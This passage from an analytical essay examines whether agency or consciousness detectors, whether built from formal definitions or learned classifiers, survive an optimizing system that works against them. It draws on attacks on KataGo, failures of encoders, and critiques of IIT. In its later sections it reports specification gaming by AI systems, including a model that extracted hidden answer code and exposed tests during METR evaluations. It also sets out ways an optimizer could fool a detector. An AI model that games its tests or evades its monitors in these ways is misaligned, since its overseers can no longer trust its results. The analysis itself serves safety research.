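In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and the adversary could query that copy on any position.

The first adversary got the Go program KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that forbade such passes, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the protected program. This one got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

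The ring attack used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to play well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo used 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games without help from a computer.

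KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two others. For the first of these others, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the second, they built a program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's. The table compares adversaries from before each defense with ones trained against it. The number of search steps per move is in parentheses where known.

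| Program | Earlier adversaries' wins | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0 of 50 games (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Low single digits | 81% (512) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo had learned from one didn't carry over smoothly to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found another kind of attack on the December 2023 version, which led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 search steps, after training with 6% as much computation as KataGo.

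The defenses did increase the computing needed for a successful attack. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move. Another adversary, trained with about a quarter of the defended program's computing, still won 42% at 65,536 steps. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo require too much computing to be practical. Tseng and colleagues say that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might suffice. In the nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them.

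### What carries over to agency detectors

Go should have been an easy case for resisting attack. The programs were far better than any person, an attacker could only make legal moves, and training already consisted of games against an opponent. An agency detector would start with fewer of these advantages, and a planner that checks its plans against the detector can query it as freely as the adversaries queried KataGo. Hiding the detector would help somewhat. Without further training, the ring adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But people have since beaten both by playing the same strategy themselves.

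The image tests artificially limit attackers to small changes. A quarry system can make large ones, such as putting up a fence or flooding a burrow, so S in Madry and colleagues' formula would have to include every plan the system could carry out. The formula also relies on the limit to keep its labels correct, because it assumes that a slightly altered photo of a bird still shows a bird. That assumption failed for some of Bartoldson and colleagues' photos, and it is even less safe for a site, where a few grams of poison can kill every agent in a burrow.

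Changing a site also takes material and energy, and the quarry can't set each sensor reading separately, the way an attacker can set each pixel in an image. The experiments measure effort in computation and queries, so they don't show how often a theoretical error would be practical to exploit at a real site.

Retraining is harder to transfer to settings without reliable labels. The rules of Go determine who won, and a school mathematics problem has a known answer, so researchers could tell when a program had failed and what it should have done. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that an AI free to rearrange the world could create situations for which nobody has labels. Asking people to label each one would be slow, and people make exploitable errors too. They may not even agree on how to label a new kind of machine.

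The same lack of labels makes it hard to know when to stop optimizing. In the reward model experiments, the small model's score kept rising after the true score started to fall, and the researchers saw the peak only because they could check the larger model's score. A designer who limits how many plans a quarry system may compare would have to choose the limit without seeing where the true score peaks.

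## Formal tests that depend on learned perception

The attacks on image classifiers and Go programs give designers a reason to prefer written definitions, which have no trained weights to exploit. But a definition applies to variables such as a mouse's position, policy or boundary, while a detector at a quarry receives pixels and sound. An encoder, usually a trained network, has to turn those readings into variables, and an optimizer can attack the encoder instead of the definition.

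### The composition argument

Let x be the state of a site, e(x) the variables that the sensors and encoder output, and T a formal test, so that the detector's verdict is T(e(x)). Suppose an optimizer finds a site x′ that contains an agent but has the same encoding as some empty site x₀, so that e(x′) = e(x₀). Then T(e(x′)) = T(e(x₀)), and one of the two verdicts must be wrong. If T correctly finds no agent at x₀, it misses the agent at x′. Changing T can't make both verdicts correct, because T receives the same input for both sites.

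Suppose T is perfect, and the encoder correctly encodes 99% of ordinary sites but only 50% of the sites an optimizer has prepared. If every encoding error reverses the verdict, the detector is also correct on 99% of ordinary sites and 50% of prepared ones. A plain classifier that was correct on 95% of ordinary sites and 60% of prepared ones would do better against the optimizer.

Repeated observation corrects random errors but not errors of this kind. Suppose a mouse goes right in 80% of runs before the cheese moves and in 60% afterward. An encoder that reports the correct side 99% of the time shows about 79% and 60%, so the mouse's adaptation is still visible. An encoder that is right half the time shows 50% in both conditions, and more runs will not reveal that the mouse adapts.

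Defenders of formal definitions can answer that a definition changes what a network has to learn. People can label a mouse's position and retrain an encoder that gets it wrong, even if they disagree about what counts as an agent. Small errors, such as misplacing the mouse by a centimeter, may also leave the test's result unchanged. Tests that need only positions have these advantages, but most of the proposed tests need more information.

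### What each test needs from an encoder

Measuring leakage across a boundary requires an encoder that identifies the interior, the boundary and the environment. In the earlier example of a brain implant that responds to a gate, infiltration was about 0.53 bits. If the encoder reads the gate correctly only half the time, measured infiltration falls to zero. Misreading the boundary can instead make leakage appear where there is none. Suppose the inside and outside both copy a boundary variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so they share no further information once that variable is known. If the encoder reports the boundary correctly 99% of the time, measured leakage is 0.08 bits, and at 50% it is a full bit. An optimizer that induces these errors could therefore hide an intrusion or make a mouse seem to have no boundary.

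Computing a compression score requires the system's decisions, the information it responds to and the outcomes it might want. MacDermott and colleagues add that computing MEG takes more than observation, because the inspector must also be able to run other policies in the same environment and measure their outcomes. A mouse that moves toward the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG score of 0.19 nats. The score barely changes if the encoder reads the mouse's moves correctly 99% of the time, but it falls to zero if the encoder is right only 50% of the time.

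Causal discovery requires the most preparation. In the online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary, Ryan Carey, who also studies causal models of agents, pointed out that the method needs variables already sorted into mechanisms and ordinary (object-level) variables. To apply it to a physical system, an inspector must know what counts as a policy and which of the policy's causes represent the effects of the system's actions. A mouse's next move can't influence the policy that produces it, so the policy can respond only to something that represents the move's likely effects. Carey doubted that these questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it.

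Tom Everitt, a member of the team, agreed that the method relies on this division but pointed to an appendix that derives it for situations that repeat. There, an inspector needs to know only the object-level variables, including the mouse's choice and the location of the cheese, but an encoder still has to supply them. Zac Kenton, another member, expected that merging variables into coarser ones would preserve whether there is any agent, but not the number of agents or which variables count as decisions. He had no results to support this. If he is right, a crude encoder might be enough for the quarry rule, at least when nobody is trying to fool it.

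An inspector who experiments must also know which variable each action changed. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this with a dialogue. Sofia claims that A causes B and asks Omar to set B to 5, predicting that A will not change. A does change, so she objects that he also intervened on A. She accepts the experiment only when the results match her prediction. If people decide what counts as an intervention in this way, every causal model that fits the passive observations passes every experiment. A quarry system could likewise dismiss any sign that a mouse adapts by arguing that the inspector disturbed something besides the cheese. The inspector should therefore state beforehand which physical actions count as moving the cheese.

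### Learned approximations of definitions

Researchers also use learned models when a definition requires too much computation. Xu and Rivera, for example, used classifiers to estimate a ratio that would have taken too long to calculate exactly.

MacDermott and colleagues can compute MEG reliably for a known goal in a small world, because they only have to fit one number, β, and the fit has a single peak. When the goal is unknown, they search with a neural network, which gives only a lower bound on MEG. The bound varies with the network's random starting weights, so they average several runs. In larger worlds, they would also have to estimate expected payoffs, for example by sampling, which would make the bound approximate.

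An optimizer can exploit the search even if the definition has no flaws. Suppose each run of the search has a 30% chance of finding an ordinary mouse's goal, so that ten independent runs all miss it about 3% of the time. If the optimizer builds a system whose goal has only a 1% chance of being found in each run, ten independent runs all miss it about 90% of the time.

A learned search for goals is safer when someone can check what it finds. If the network proposes a goal, an inspector can compute the exact score for that goal, so a poor search can't make a clockwork mouse seem more goal-directed than it is. This check helps when a rule sets a quota of agents, but it does little for a rule that protects agents, because the inspector has nothing to check if the search finds no goal.

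### Recovering the right variables from data

Designers could answer much of the composition argument by proving that an encoder had learned the right variables, but correct verdicts during training don't prove this. Neuro-symbolic systems feed a network's output into fixed logical rules, and they can satisfy every rule even when the network has learned the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls these errors reasoning shortcuts. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) describes a driving system that learns to stop correctly while confusing pedestrians with red lights, because it has to stop for both. The error appears only when another task reuses the concepts. A quarry detector might confuse mice with buried gas pipes if digging has to stop for either.

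*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that a set of rules can't prevent reasoning shortcuts if the rules still hold after swapping two concepts. Rules that exclude every such swap may still allow more complicated errors.

Causal representation learning tries to recover hidden variables and the causal links between them from data such as images. It usually assumes that the data equal g(Z), where Z contains the hidden variables and g is an unknown process that turns them into pixels. Without further assumptions, the problem has no unique solution, even if the hidden variables don't influence each other. Suppose the positions of a mouse and a piece of cheese are independent and follow normal distributions with the same variance. Their sum and difference are then also independent and normal, so an encoder that outputs the sum and difference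 fits the images equally well. Moving the cheese changes both of the encoder's outputs, so a causal test that needs one variable for the cheese won't have one.

Researchers therefore compare environments in which the causal mechanisms differ. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, distinguish hard interventions from soft ones. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, as when an experimenter carries the mouse to a square. A soft intervention changes how the variable responds to its causes, as when the ice becomes more slippery. Many results require hard interventions, changes to one variable at a time, or knowledge of which variables changed. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) cites a result that needs two hard interventions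 on every hidden variable, which an inspector can hardly arrange before finding out what the variables are.

Ng and colleagues avoid all three requirements. They assume that g is smooth and maps different states to different images, and that each hidden variable is a smooth function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. Given enough environments that differ in the right ways, they recover the complete causal graph. For a chain of three variables, one of their assumptions alone requires nine environments.

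Their theorem still leaves each variable ambiguous, determining it only up to a function of itself and its "surrounding parents", which are direct causes that also directly cause everything the variable causes. In a continuous version of the mouse's graph, D → X → U, the payoff U causes nothing, so X automatically counts as a surrounding parent of U. The recovered payoff may therefore mix getting the cheese with being on the right-hand square. This is a serious problem for an agent test, which uses the payoff to identify what the mouse wants.

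These theorems describe what a method could recover from infinite data, as *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) makes explicit. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a light tunnel with five known inputs: the brightness of red, green and blue lights, and the angles of two polarizing filters. The methods had to recover these inputs from camera images and, in some cases, other sensor readings. None did so consistently:

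- One method's estimates had a mean correlation with the true inputs of 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones.
- Another recovered the color of the light but not the filter angles, although separate sensors measured each angle almost perfectly.
- The last failed on both real and simulated data.

An ordinary network trained on labeled images recovered all five inputs reliably, so the images did contain the information. Gamella and colleagues tested only one method from each of three families, and scarce public code limited their choice, so other methods might perform better. For now, a designer who needs a mouse's position would do better to train the encoder on images labeled with that position, but the encoder is then an ordinary learned classifier. The theorems also assume that g stays the same. An optimizer can change g by fogging the lens, and if an occupied burrow then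 looks identical to an empty one, no encoder can tell them apart.

### Software, simulations and physics

Software can supply some variables exactly. CliffWorld, the grid used to test MEG, stores the agent's square, so nobody has to infer it from a picture. A definition that can be computed keeps its full advantage over a classifier there, but its result may not hold outside the simulation. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they act differently at the start and so spend their time in different situations. A policy could therefore score low in a simulated quarry and high in a real one.

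Developers can also read every activation in a neural network exactly, but the activations aren't labeled as "goal" or "policy". When Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm's variables directly to individual neurons, the match was generally worse than with any learned map. Yet their most flexible maps found algorithms even in untrained networks. So exact access to a network doesn't remove the need for an encoder, and we don't have such access to animals like field mice.

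Other definitions start from physics or programs. Oesterheld's formula applies to the cells of an automaton and Kosoy's measure to programs, so neither needs a variable for the mouse's position. Someone who knew the complete physical state of a site could apply them without an encoder, but an AI system has to infer that state from its sensors.

Exact inference would make hiding mice pointless in some cases. Suppose 30% of similar banks contain mice, and fog makes the sensor readings equally likely whether or not mice are present. The probability of mice then stays at 30%, so a rule that permits digging only when that probability is below one in a million would forbid digging. But no computer could carry out exact inference over every possible arrangement of atoms in a bank, so designers would approximate it with trained networks, which can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

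### Natural latents

Natural latents offer a way to choose variables that different encoders should share. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known.
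- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for two separate chunks of the gas. We can estimate the temperature from either chunk, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give us almost no information about the other.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's hidden variables both satisfy mediation. The theorem is that Alice can guarantee hers is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If it is, X₁ and X₂ each reveal its value. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable, his variable must reveal that value too. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice's must be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

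The result also holds approximately. If X₁ and X₂ still share ε_med bits once Bob's variable is known, and each leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Suppose two cameras each show whether a mouse is on the left or right with 1% error, which leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty. An encoder that captures everything the cameras have in common (ε_med = 0) leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the mouse's side. The best guess from the encoder's output is therefore wrong at most 8% of the time.

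The theorem might help even with policies, which Carey considered hard to identify. In Wentworth and Lorell's example of 1,000 rolls of a biased die, the first and second 500 rolls yield nearly the same estimate of the bias and are independent once the bias is known. Similarly, if the same decision rule can be inferred from either of two long records of a mouse's choices, and the records are otherwise unrelated, that rule is approximately a natural latent, and any encoder that accounts for what the records have in common must contain it. A mouse that keeps learning fits this description less well.

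Natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem doesn't locate them inside an encoder, so someone still has to work out which part of the encoder corresponds to "policy". For a detector under attack, a bigger problem is that the error bounds are averages, which can hide a rare but total failure, as average infiltration can. An optimizer can search for a situation in which the encoder fails to detect whether a mouse is present, and then bring it about. It can also cover one of the cameras, which removes the redundancy. Natural latents give designers a principled reason to choose some variables over others, but they don't make an encoder reliable under optimization.

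### Comparing several encoders

A detector could run the same test on variables from several encoders and permit digging only if every result is "no agent". *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes a related use of ensembles, groups of models trained to differ. When the data fit two readings of a concept equally well, a single model may settle on one even though the data don't favor it. The models in a diverse ensemble can split between the two readings, which shows that the meaning is uncertain.

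On real images from the light tunnel, five runs of one method with different random starts produced very different causal graphs. That disagreement would have warned an inspector who didn't know the true inputs. On simulated images, all five graphs were exactly two edge changes away from the true graph. If the runs made the same two mistakes, comparing the graphs would not have revealed them.

Suppose five encoders each miss a disguised mouse half the time, and their errors are independent. About 3% of disguises will get past all five, so an optimizer that tries 1,000 will find about 31 that work. If the encoders were trained on the same data, it will probably find more. Different kinds of sensors offer better protection than extra networks that process the same pixels. To get past a camera, a microphone and an oxygen meter together, the quarry system has to use material and energy on the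 burrow itself, which isn't worthwhile if digging somewhere else would take less.

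## When an exact definition is exactly wrong

Even with a perfect encoder and unlimited computing power, a detector fails if its definition picks out the wrong property. Critics say integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since the early 2000s, has this flaw. The theory defines consciousness by a system's causal structure and assigns every physical system a number, Φ (phi), for how conscious it is. This would give a designer who wanted to protect moral patients a very exact criterion.

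### How the theory measures consciousness

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, start from five features that they take every experience to have. One is unity. Seeing "HONEYMOON" is different from seeing "HONEY" on the left and "MOON" on the right. They infer that whatever physically produces an experience must be unified too, so that any cut through it would destroy some of its causal power over itself. Φ measures how much of this power the least damaging cut destroys. Another is that an experience has definite limits, so when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ counts as conscious.

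The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist* (2014), uses an earlier version of Φ that is easier to state. A system has n elements, and a fixed rule computes their next states from their present ones. To measure a cut between groups A and B, hold B at its present state, set A at random, and count how many bits of variation this causes in B's next state. That number is EI(A → B), and adding the reverse direction gives

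Φ(A, B) = EI(A → B) + EI(B → A).

Suppose four switches form two pairs, and the switches in each pair copy each other. A cut between the pairs severs no connections, so Φ is zero. In general, the calculation divides Φ(A, B) for each cut by the number of elements in the smaller group, because a small group can't carry much information. It then picks the cut with the lowest result. The system's Φ is the value of Φ(A, B) at that cut before the division.

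### Aaronson's counterexample

Consider a system of two numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 6. At every step, x becomes x + y and y becomes x + 2y, with each result replaced by its remainder after division by 7. If we set y at random, the new x is equally likely to be any of the seven values, which is about 2.8 bits of variation. Setting x at random has the same effect on the new y. Φ is therefore about 5.6 bits, as much information as the two numbers can hold, even though the system only does simple arithmetic.

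Aaronson's system treats n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n points, using remainders after division by a large prime p. CD and DVD players use similar arithmetic to correct errors. Every group of outputs depends as much as possible on every group of inputs, so all cuts tie for the lowest score per element. But the tied cuts have full values ranging from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p, so Φ is undefined.

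To break the tie, Aaronson uses only n/2 points and stores each value twice. Φ is then (n/2) log₂ p, half the information in the system. If n were around 10¹⁴, which he thinks existing computers could manage, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. He notes that, ironically, he guaranteed a high Φ by making the parts depend on each other less.

One objection is that each gate in a real machine has only a few wires, which might bring Φ back down. Aaronson answers with expander graphs, networks in which each gate can have as few as three wires but every group of gates feeds into a larger group. He didn't calculate Φ for a physical circuit of this kind, but he is confident that someone could build one with a high Φ.

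### Tononi's conscious grid

Aaronson recounts in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi accepted the conclusion and went further, saying that a large network of XOR gates would be conscious even if it were a plain square grid. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Cutting a grid of n gates in half severs about √n connections, so Φ grows roughly as √n, and a grid of a million gates would have a Φ of about 1,000. Cutting a line of gates severs only one connection, so its Φ stays tiny at any length.

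Tononi argues that common sense is a poor guide, since people once found it obvious that the Sun circles the Earth. He would judge the theory by established facts about the brain. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose nearly all of it report no loss of consciousness. The theory explains this, because the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently.

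Tononi and Koch add evidence from magnetic pulses applied to the brain. A pulse sets off a widespread and varied response in conscious people, but the response stays local or becomes uniform in deep sleep or under general anesthesia. An index of this complexity, inspired by the theory, was high in every conscious person tested. They propose confirming the theory in people who can describe their experiences, then extending it to newborns, animals and machines.

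Aaronson replies that the argument from the cerebellum relies on the kind of intuition that Tononi rejects. The cerebellum might have experiences of its own that it can't report, and if we can assume it doesn't, we can assume the same of a grid. Aaronson compares a theory of consciousness to a new thermometer. If the thermometer reads lower in boiling water than in ice, we replace it, because "hot" means whatever boiling water has more of. Similarly, he thinks any definition of consciousness has to classify people as conscious and rocks as not conscious before anyone trusts it about fish or AI systems. In *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, Aaronson (2019) adds that we have no independent measure of consciousness to check a theory against.

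A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that we can feel the heat of many things but the consciousness of only one. Someone who had felt heat only in an electric kettle might be sure that a frying pan can't get hot, because it has no switch. This is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about whether grids are conscious, but it doesn't support Φ. The pulse experiments don't show that Φ is correct either, because they compare states of human brains, and many rival definitions could also distinguish those states.

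The theory would be better supported if its axioms implied Φ and no other measure. Aaronson found no such derivation in the papers he read and points out that the formula has changed between versions. Tononi and Koch acknowledge that nobody has proved that their axioms about experience imply a unique set of physical requirements.

Critics also disagree about which part of the theory to replace. Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, argues that Φ may be a bad measure of integration, in which case a better measure might still identify conscious systems. *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021) holds that Φ measures how effectively a network transfers information globally, and that it is a mistake to equate this with consciousness. Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, asks what it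 could even mean for a grid to have ten times as much consciousness as a person, a question that anyone who weighed harms by Φ would need to answer.

### What an optimizer could do with Φ

If the quarry system had to keep total Φ on its land above some level, it could clear the mice and install XOR grids. It could also exploit the rule that only the system with the highest Φ counts. Tononi and Koch predict that if a device linked two people's brains closely enough, a single mind would replace their separate minds. By the same reasoning, if the quarry system wired 50 mice together closely enough, only one conscious being would be left to protect.

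AI developers would have an easier way to avoid duties to their systems. In a feed-forward network, signals never loop back, and the theory gives all such networks a Φ of zero. Tononi and Koch note that for a limited number of time steps, a feed-forward network can reproduce the behavior of any network with feedback, though it usually needs many more parts. A developer could rebuild an AI system this way and claim that it can't be harmed because it isn't conscious. If IIT is correct, the rebuilt system has no experience, but if IIT is wrong, a detector could calculate Φ correctly and its result could still be used to justify mistreating a conscious being.

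Calculating Φ for an animal is also far beyond any computer. A roundworm's 302 neurons can be split into two groups in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways, and Aaronson conjectures that even approximating Φ is intractable in general. But his own systems are so regular that he could work out their Φ on paper. An optimizer could therefore prove that its grids qualify for protection, even though nobody could prove that a mouse does.

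### Hand-written criteria under optimization

Nobody has yet optimized the world against Φ, but programmers have long trained AI systems on hand-written reward functions. This has often led to specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the written criterion without doing what its author wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program circled in a lagoon without ever finishing the race, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, and scored on average about 20% more than human players. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it.

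More capable systems now do this to the tests that people use to measure them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated at a higher detected rate than any other public model it had tested on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts:

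| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Excluded from the data | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counts as success | Over 270 | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, and counting them as failures works only for cheating that METR detects. METR also warns that if later models misbehave less openly, they may have learned to evade detection. Similarly, a drop in the recorded evasions of an agent detector could mean that more evasions are going unnoticed.

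These cases show that optimizers can exploit a criterion even when it is written down. Optimizers exploit learned reward models too, so the cases don't show that a learned criterion would do better.

### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. The first is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance what is forbidden, and the second is a standard, because a court decides afterward what counted as excessive. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply and make it harder for people to know what the law allows. Kaplow therefore favored rules for situations that arise often. If a rule takes 1,000 extra hours to write and saves 4 hours per case, the time saved equals the extra writing time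 after 250 cases.

That calculation changes when people search for gaps in a rule, because once one taxpayer's lawyers find a gap, thousands of others can soon use it. US tax law therefore adds a standard to its detailed rules. Under the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into statute in 2010, a transaction that follows every detailed rule can still lose its tax benefits if it doesn't meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from the tax savings. METR does something similar when it overrules an automatic scorer because a model cheated.

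A structural definition of agency is a rule in Kaplow's sense, like a speed limit, because it settles every case before the optimizer acts. A learned classifier with fixed weights is also a rule, although it weighs many factors and nobody can read it. A standard would need a person or a separate system to judge each plan afterward and reject any plan whose main purpose was to change the detector's output. The quarry's operator would then be less certain about where digging is allowed. Some judgments would also come too late, since a mouse's death can't be reversed the way unpaid tax can be recovered.

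### Defining agency when moral status was wanted

A definition of agency can fail a designer because it misidentifies agents, or because the designer needed to know about moral status instead. If a frozen policy that runs a quarry competently is an agent, the causal definition is wrong to exclude it, and someone can try to repair the definition. Such a repair would not help a designer who wanted to find beings that can suffer. Kagan and colleagues, who propose an information-processing test for agency, state that two systems can fit the same description without having the same moral status.

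A person having a vivid nightmare may lie still in bed. An inspector who measures behavior sees no choices to predict, and moving a reward doesn't change what the sleeper does. The inspector correctly reports that nothing is acting, but the sleeper is frightened. Tononi and Koch also describe brain-damaged patients who can't move or speak but respond to commands by activating particular brain areas. A detector that reads brain scans might recognize such a patient as an agent, while one that tracks movement would not.

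Action without feeling is harder to establish. Kagan and colleagues discuss people with a form of blindsight, who respond to objects they aren't aware of seeing but are otherwise conscious. The clearest candidate for a whole agent that feels nothing is Tononi and Koch's feed-forward copy of a human brain, which would behave exactly like a person for a limited time. The table compares the results of a behavioral test with those of IIT.

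| System | Behavioral test | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Motionless dreamer | No agent | Conscious |
| Feed-forward copy of a person | Agent | Not conscious |
| Brain simulation that controls a robot | Agent | Almost no experience |
| Large square grid of XOR gates | No agent | Conscious |

Many philosophers would reject IIT's conclusions about the copy and the simulation. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on what a system's parts do, whatever they are made of, so they would consider a faithful simulation of a brain as conscious as the original. Better measurements of agency can't settle this disagreement, because both sides agree on how the simulation behaves.

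Perfecting an agency detector may therefore do little for moral patients. Suppose a site has 600 beings that act and feel, and 200 that feel but don't act. A detector that classifies agency correctly 90% of the time flags 540 of the first group and, by mistake, 20 of the second, so it protects 560 of the 800 beings that feel. A perfect detector protects all 600 of the first group but none of the second, so the 20 flagged by mistake lose their protection.

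Neth calls a measure like this a correlated proxy, meaning that someone cares about one feature but measures another because the two usually go together. An optimizer has reason to change the measured feature without changing the other. At the quarry, it could give the mice a drug that paralyzes them without dulling pain. The detector would then correctly classify the mice as non-agents by a behavioral test, even though they would still feel pain from the digging.

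### Whose errors are worse

A flawed definition makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions hold, and anyone can work out those conditions by reading it. Aaronson found his counterexample by reasoning from the formula alone, whereas the researchers who attacked KataGo had to train an adversary over many games to find its weakness. A critic can therefore expose a bad definition before anyone relies on it, but an optimizer can also exploit it on the first attempt.

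Publishing a definition is safer when critics have time to examine it, are at least as capable as the optimizer, and can still get it changed. A classifier may be better when the optimizer reasons better than the critics, provided the optimizer has no copy of the classifier and can't query it freely. A planner that checks its plans against the classifier doesn't meet that condition.

The number of sites also matters. Suppose 100 quarries rely on one definition, which has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that works everywhere, and another 100 use separately trained classifiers, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. The average number of failures is 10 in both cases. With the definition, there's a 90% chance that every site is safe and a 10% chance that none is. With the classifiers, some site will almost certainly fail, but the chance of more than 25 failures is below one in 10,000.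 The classifiers are the safer choice if the mice can recolonize a few ruined sites from their neighbors, while the definition is safer if even one failure is unacceptable. In practice, the quarries would probably all run copies of one classifier, so a disguise that fooled one copy would fool them all.

If a classifier mistakes an XOR grid for a conscious being, developers can quickly patch it by adding correctly labeled grids to the training data, but they can't be sure that it won't make the same mistake about a different circuit. Someone who revises a definition, however, can sometimes prove that the new version excludes every circuit of a given kind. A short definition also can't include many exceptions, so a few clear cases are enough to refute it. Aaronson's list of things that are obviously conscious or obviously not is in effect a small set of labels, which a definition has to match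 just as a classifier does.

Clear cases can correct a definition only if its supporters accept them. Tononi accepts that the grid is conscious and regards this as a discovery, so the strongest known counterexample to IIT gives him no reason to revise the theory. A regulator who agreed with him could enforce IIT for decades without finding evidence of a mistake, because XOR grids would pass every inspection even if they had replaced mice.

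## Attributing agency and moral status too widely on purpose

A designer who can't tell which definition or classifier is right can still choose which kind of mistake to make. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a test that would err in only one direction. He worried that an AI system searching for the most accurate models to predict people might create models detailed enough to be people themselves. The system could create and discard millions of these models while testing hypotheses, and discarding each one might kill a person.

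A nonperson predicate is a test that outputs 1 for every person, and either 0 or 1 for anything else. A 0 guarantees that a program isn't a person, while a 1 means "don't know". If an AI runs only programs that get a 0, it never creates a person by accident. The designer only needs to understand consciousness well enough to recognize some things that lack it, which doesn't require a full theory.

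Allowing "don't know" also avoids a limit from computability theory. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will behave in a given way, but an algorithm that can return "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer.

The test is hard to make useful. Yudkowsky remarks in *Nonperson predicate* that the rule "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person" never clears a person as a nonperson, but nobody could build a working AI from only the things it clears. Suppose the quarry system has to predict whether its workers will accept a new schedule. A table of past attendance is clearly not a person but predicts poorly, while a simulation of each worker's reasoning predicts well but might be a person. The test has to clear some model between these two, and the system's search for accuracy will tend to find any flaw in the test that lets a simulated worker through.

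Yudkowsky questions using a size limit as the predicate, asking how anyone knows that a human mind is the simplest one that can be sentient. He also rejects the reply that a model with abstract parts can't be conscious, because those parts still take part in the computation. A commenter on his post asked why the AI couldn't work out the answer itself. To do so, it would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious in the process. Butnaru adds that the predicate must not run a person while evaluating one. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no nontrivial predicate to offer.

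### Setting a threshold from the cost of each error

A nonperson predicate allows no misses, which is more than testing on examples can guarantee. A weaker rule allows some misses and weighs them against false alarms. Let p be the probability that a site contains an agent, M the cost of digging where there is one, and F the cost of leaving an empty site alone. On average, protecting the site is better when

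p · M > (1 − p) · F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A designer who accepts that ratio should leave a site alone even when it is almost certainly empty.

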